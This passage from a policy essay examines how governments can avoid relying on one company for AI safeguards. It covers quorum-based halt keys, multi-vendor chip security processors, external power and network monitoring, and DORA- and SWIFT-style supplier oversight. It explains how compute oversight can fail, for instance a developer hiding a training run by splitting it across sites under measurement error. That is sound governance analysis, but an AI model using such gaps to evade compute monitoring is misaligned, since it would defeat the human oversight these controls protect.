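Companies may also influence officials long before anyone drafts a rule. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews are evidence of what experts worry about, but they do not measure how often capture occurs.

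The US government as a whole has not acted as though Nvidia controlled it, either. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, the Securities and Exchange Commission is examining whether Nvidia misled investors, and both parties in Congress have attacked the company. The November rule on remote access also threatens some of Nvidia's sales. But these actions come from different parts of the government, and the Commerce Department, which issues the licences and will audit the location records, could still be too lenient.

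Enforcement records would offer the best test. Suppose the department normally penalises 30% of foreign data centres that cannot account for their chips. If ten comparable cases involved companies in which Nvidia had invested, the chance of all ten ending without a penalty at that normal rate would be about 2.8% (0.7<sup>10</sup>). Outsiders can make this comparison only if the department publishes the cases it drops as well as the penalties it imposes.

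## Ways to reduce dependence on one company

Better audits can show whether a supplier is doing its job, but a government that cannot replace the supplier may have to accept any problems the audits reveal. The government has more choice if several parties share control of the safety measure, if other companies can supply it, or if the government can run it without the supplier.

### Quorum approval

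Suppose one regulator can order an AI system to halt. In a real emergency it wrongly refuses 10% of the time, and when there is no emergency it wrongly approves 5% of requests. Quorum approval would instead give five separate parties a part of the key and let any three of them order a halt. If each makes the same mistakes as the regulator, independently of the others, a necessary halt fails only when at least three wrongly refuse:

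(10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup>) + (5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9) + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five holders refuse. Replacing 10% with 5% in the same sum gives the chance of an unnecessary halt, about 0.1%. Changing the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

| Holders who must agree to a halt | A necessary halt fails | An unnecessary halt goes ahead |
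|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | Almost never |

For a research job that is easy to restart, two of five might be the better rule. Requiring all five would make it hard to stop anything quickly.

The usual way to split a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7 and the curve is y = 7 + 2x + x<sup>2</sup>. The five holders receive its heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of them can work out the curve and find its height at x = 0, which is the secret. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because parabolas through their points can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers.

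A key could be stolen at the moment its holders reassemble it. *TeeDAO* (2026) describes threshold signatures, which let enough holders sign jointly without reassembling the key. In the basic version, a stolen share works forever. Newer versions regularly replace the shares while keeping the same key, so a thief has to steal three shares between one replacement and the next.

With chip licences, the holders would approve continued operation instead of a halt because, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out, an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. If three of five holders must sign each licence, any three can stop the chips by refusing or not answering. If each holder is out of reach 1% of the time, requiring all five signatures would delay 4.9% of renewals, while requiring three would delay only about 0.001%.

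### When one order moves every holder

These figures hold only if the five holders decide independently. If there is a 5% chance in an emergency that a single court order forbids all five from halting the system, the chance of failure rises from 0.9% to 5.8%, and better judgement by the holders could reduce it only slightly. If one government can always command all five, that government alone decides whether the system is halted.

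A government that controls two holders may be able to get the decision it wants. To block a necessary halt, it needs only one of the other three to refuse by mistake, which happens 27% of the time. To get an unnecessary halt, it needs one of them to approve by mistake, which happens 14% of the time. Both rates are higher than the single regulator's, provided that regulator is independent.

A quorum already protects one of the internet's most important keys. Since 2010 the Californian non-profit ICANN has managed the key that signs the top level of the domain name system, the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. It keeps the signing equipment at two sites. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, and at least three of the seven must attend before the equipment can be used. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a signing ceremony by four days because a safe would not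 open. Both sites are in the United States, so an American court could order ICANN to lock them, wherever the volunteers live.

An AI quorum would therefore need holders in several countries, each with its own staff, equipment and legal advice. Five American companies would not be enough, because the Commerce Department could write to all of them at the same time.

### Who would get a vote

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each chip licence, so that nobody could forge a licence with one leaked key. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the idea to training runs, which would need signatures from several parties to start.

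The most detailed analysis of the voting is by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They imagine AI chips with a small security processor that enforces rules agreed between states. In their basic design, every major state or bloc must sign a change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, so chip owners must install the latest version. A majority can extend the current rules if the states cannot agree on new ones.

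Without that extension, one state could threaten to let everybody's chips lock up unless the others met its demands. With only three blocs, two could still make this threat against the third by refusing to extend. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly renew the old ones for its own data centres.

Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise write a rule that slowed one country's chips. But if everyone has a veto, the state least worried about AI decides how strict the rules are. Letting chips keep doing small jobs after their rules expire would lower the stakes, since a hospital's model could keep running, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

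Ansari gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what happens when one fails to respond. The cryptography is much more developed than the politics. Nvidia could split its own firmware key among several holders without waiting for a treaty. This would protect against a thief or a rogue employee, but not against an order to the company.

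### Checks that work on any maker's chips

Even if the quorum worked perfectly, Nvidia would still make the hardware that checks the signatures. To depend less on Nvidia, a verifier needs checks that also work on chips from AMD, Google or Huawei.

Competing chip companies have already shared part of the necessary design. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia presented Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that proves its identity and checks its firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends open designs for security processors because outsiders can compare them with scans of randomly chosen chips. However, a flaw in a shared design affects every company that uses it.

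A device can also contain security processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions. With three of them, two can outvote one that is faulty or built to give false results. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, where each bloc makes one processor and the device locks if their answers differ. This prevents either bloc from faking a result alone, but lets either stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. If each processor fails 1% of the time, a pair that must agree locks the device about 2% of the time, while a three-way vote fails only about 0.03% of the time.

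Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost of duplication with an example in which security overhead rises from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. On a $30,000 chip, the extra 5% is $1,500, or $1.5 billion for a million chips. That is a lot for a regulator, but an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres can afford it.

### Measuring from outside the chip

A verifier can avoid relying on the chip's own security by attaching separate devices. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a trusted computer checks whether it matches the job the operator declared. Sensors record the electricity the chips use, so the verifier can look for undeclared work.

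The main advantage is that some of these devices could go onto chips already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips with insecure hardware, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. A sensor for every chip would still mean making and installing millions of devices, but 5 million chips in racks of 72 would need about 70,000 sensors if each rack had one.

Using fewer sensors makes the errors larger, though. If the readings at a site with 20,000 chips leave 5% of the work unexplained, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations are unaccounted for in 90 days. A developer could then hide a training run above the European threshold by splitting it across four such sites. Baker and colleagues think outside measurements suit rules that can tolerate errors of this kind.

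Network taps are useless on encrypted traffic unless the verifier gets the key, and the most thorough ones require changes to the equipment that links the chips, much of which Nvidia also makes. Some parts are easier to swap. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that Amazon replaces the network cards in Nvidia's large rack systems with its own, and that many servers have a standard plug-in management module that a verifier could exchange for a secure one.

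A tap could also be used for spying, so Baker and colleagues would limit how much data the devices can send out and would let both sides examine them.

### The trouble with many suppliers

Open standards do not guarantee that customers will use several suppliers. In 2023, AT&T decided to move its American mobile network to equipment with open interfaces, which are supposed to let operators mix manufacturers. But it signed a deal worth up to about $14 billion with one company, Ericsson. A single supplier is easier to manage and is clearly responsible when something breaks.

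More suppliers also mean more keys to protect. If each of five chipmakers has a 2% chance of leaking its signing key in a given year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. The verifier can limit the damage by accepting each company's key only for that company's chips. A leak at AMD would then not affect Nvidia's chips, whereas a leak at a sole supplier would disable the whole system.

Scher and Thiergart give a different argument for concentration, which is that fewer governments have to take part in an agreement if few countries have much AI compute. This resembles Barnett's case for limiting chip production to a few producers. Governments can concentrate chips without depending on one company for monitoring if they keep the chips in a small number of monitored places and have several independent organisations do the monitoring. Adding a second verifier creates some paperwork,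 while adding a second country that makes advanced chips means another government has to agree to inspections.

### Supervising the supplier directly

Financial regulators in Europe supervise the cloud companies that banks rely on as well as the banks themselves. They do this because each bank can negotiate its own contract with Amazon, but none can judge what would happen if Amazon failed all of them at once. AI regulators would have the same difficulty.

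The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. That November, EU regulators named 19 companies as critical to the finance industry, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the regulators started with registers in which banks and insurers list their technology contracts to choose the companies.

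Each critical supplier has a lead regulator, which can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €73 billion a year, the maximum is €2 million a day, or about €360 million in total. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates but then ignores the recommendations. The regulator can publicise the refusal, and national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the service, but this threat is weak if the banks have no alternative supplier.

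EU regulators may also be unable to control suppliers' American parent companies. DORA requires a critical supplier from outside the EU to have a subsidiary there, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this will give regulators over cloud companies. The Dutch government had a similar problem with Nexperia, because it could command the company's headquarters but not its Chinese factory.

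Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and two other regulators can make rules for them, gather information and take enforcement action, as the Bank's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains. The regulators can also direct a supplier to do something or, in the worst case, bar it from serving financial firms. Suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor.

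The first four critical third parties (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) came under supervision on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

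The Bank of England's financial policy committee said in 2021 that new measures were probably needed, and Parliament passed the law in 2023, but regulators still had no suppliers to supervise when the cloud outage happened in October 2025. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites that outage as a sign of how dependent British finance had become. British and EU regulators have since agreed to cooperate on the suppliers they share.

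### What AI regulators could borrow

Contract registers are probably the most useful option. A government could require every organisation that operates an AI safeguard to list the hosts, software and keys it relies on. Comparing the lists would show whether, for example, a monitor and its backup use the same login service.

The two tests British financial regulators apply to suppliers would also work well for AI. According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), regulators first consider concentration, or how many firms use the supplier and how important those firms are. They then consider materiality, or whether the supplier's failure could spread through the financial system. An AI regulator would ask how many safeguards depend on a company and what would happen if they all failed together. This would draw attention to small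 companies, such as an issuer of chip licences, as well as large ones such as Amazon.

Resilience tests would need more adaptation. Financial regulators check that a service will keep running, but an AI regulator also needs to check that the company can stop a system when ordered to. The regulator could run drills in which it starts a harmless model under a customer's account, orders the host without warning to stop it, and times the response. A few drills a year would cost little and would provide data on response times, which hosts do not currently publish.

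Neither regime is designed to deal with a supplier that uses its controls for its own benefit or on a foreign government's orders. The British one covers only suppliers' services to financial firms, and its purpose is financial stability. An AI version would also have to require suppliers to report every use of a shutdown control and name whoever ordered it.

### How central banks oversee SWIFT

The payment-message network SWIFT shows how several governments can supervise one company together. The National Bank of Belgium leads the supervision because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. It works with the central banks of large economies, including the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. A wider forum, which began in 2012, also includes others, such as the central banks of China and India.

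The overseers review SWIFT's risk management, security, reliability, planning for new technology and communication with users. They have traditionally relied more on persuasion than on formal penalties. Persuasion has some force because banks own SWIFT and the overseers have power over many of those banks. An AI chipmaker has no comparable reason to please a committee of foreign regulators, unless those regulators also control access to important markets.

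Joint oversight did not stop one government from using SWIFT for its own purposes. The central banks overseeing SWIFT learned of the US Treasury's subpoenas in 2002, but they considered the matter outside their role. Most Europeans learned of the subpoenas from newspapers in 2006. SWIFT then changed its system to keep messages between European banks in Europe, and a 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request.

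A treaty body that used Nvidia's location data could adopt the same safeguard from the start. No government would get the data until an office answering to the other parties had checked that the request served the treaty's purpose.

### Guaranteed service, step-in rights and escrow

A government can also use the contract to prepare for a supplier's failure. It is most likely to get good terms before it depends on the company, while competitors still want the work.

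A guarantee of emergency service is the simplest of these terms. American airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise to provide aircraft to the military in a crisis and receive peacetime business in return. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 of their airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. A satellite operator could promise to maintain service in a named area for a year and to give 30 days' notice of any change. Such a promise would have helped Ukraine at Kherson in 2022. It might not have helped in October 2026 if the order came from the White House, because a contract with a customer does not override orders from the supplier's government.

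Step-in rights let a government take over a service that its supplier has stopped providing properly. Britain had no such right over British Steel in April 2025, when the company's Chinese owner was preparing to let its last two blast furnaces go cold. In a single day, Parliament passed an emergency law that let ministers direct the company, and the furnaces stayed lit. The plant, the workers and the port that received the raw materials were all in Britain.

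Taking over a cloud company's data centre would be harder. Officials could enter the building, but they would need engineers who know the company's software, as well as passwords that its headquarters can cancel from abroad. A useful step-in clause would therefore require the company to train local staff, give them control of the local systems and rehearse the handover.

Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits its source code or data with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. ICANN requires the companies that run internet domains to deposit their records in escrow. When the operator of the tiny .wed domain failed in 2017, the British company Nominet took over. Software escrow often costs only a few thousand dollars a year. Deposits may be out of date or incomplete, so the customer should pay the third party to test that the code works.

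For AI chips, the escrow agent would need the firmware signing key as well as the source code, so the key could be stolen from a second place. That risk was a large part of the objection to the Clipper chip. Splitting the deposited key among five holders would reduce the danger if they did not all have to obey the same government.

### Satellites and clouds under government control

The most expensive remedy is for a government to own an alternative. The European Union is paying for most of IRIS², a planned network of about 290 communications satellites. It signed the contract in December 2024 with a group of European operators led by SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat. Public budgets will cover about €6.5 billion of the estimated €10.6 billion cost over 12 years.

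In January 2026 the European Commission was aiming to offer the first government services on IRIS² in 2029. As a stopgap, the Commission had just begun to share capacity on eight satellites that belong to five member states. Their high orbits make them suitable for messages and video calls but poor for steering drones. Even when IRIS² is complete, it will have less than a twentieth as many satellites as Starlink had in 2025, so it could carry the most important government traffic but could not do everything Ukraine uses Starlink for.

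Satellite owners can also depend on SpaceX for launches. When Europe's Ariane 6 rocket was late, the EU paid SpaceX to launch four of its Galileo navigation satellites in 2024.

IRIS² could be worth its price even if Europe never has to switch to it. A customer with a partial alternative needs less time to replace SpaceX, and in the earlier bargaining model that lowers the most SpaceX can demand.

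"Sovereign" clouds vary in how independent they are. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. It has separate systems and European staff, and Amazon says it could keep running if it lost contact with the rest of the company. But Amazon still owns it, so a US government order to the parent company might still affect it. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence firm Thales, runs Google's cloud software in its own data centres and received France's strictest cloud security certificate in December 2025. The US government would find it harder to give S3NS orders directly, but could stop Google from sending it updates.

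Replacing office software is much easier. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved most of its administration off Microsoft's products. It expected one-off costs of €9 million in 2026 and annual savings of more than €15 million in licence fees. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

Governments that buy their own AI computers still depend on the chipmaker. JUPITER, a €500 million supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025 with European and German public money, contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its owners can run it, shut it down or let inspectors in without a cloud company's permission, but they still need Nvidia for firmware, repairs and, in a few years, the next set of chips.

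Government ownership creates a conflict of interest too. A ministry that both owns a data centre and regulates AI would have to report its own violations, as Google would if it monitored Gemini, so an independent inspector would be just as necessary.

### Which failures each remedy addresses

In this table, "Worse" marks a risk that the remedy can increase.

| Remedy | The supplier refuses | The supplier cannot act | Someone misuses the control |
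|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum approval, three of five | Helps if the holders are independent | Helps if a few holders are out of reach, but not if the chips' maker fails | Helps, unless one government can command three holders |
| Quorum approval, all five | Worse: any holder can block a halt | Worse: one missing holder is enough to block it | Helps most against unnecessary halts |
| Several suppliers | Helps if customers can really switch | Helps, unless the suppliers share a component | Worse: more keys to steal, though each exposes fewer chips |
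| Measurement outside the chip | Helps, since the maker need not cooperate | Helps as a second source of evidence | Helps against false reports. Worse: the devices could spy |
| Direct supervision | Helps a little, but a ban is a weak threat against a sole supplier | Helps most, through tests and incident reports | Little effect on orders from a foreign government |
| Guaranteed service | Helps against commercial refusals | Little effect | Little effect, since the supplier's government can override it |
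| Step-in rights | Help within the government's own territory | Help if trained staff are available | Worse: the government can seize control more easily |
| Escrow of code and keys | Helps, but slowly | Helps if the supplier goes bankrupt | Worse: thieves have a second target |
| Government ownership | Helps once the alternative exists | Helps as a backup, often a smaller one | Worse: the owner may also be the regulator |
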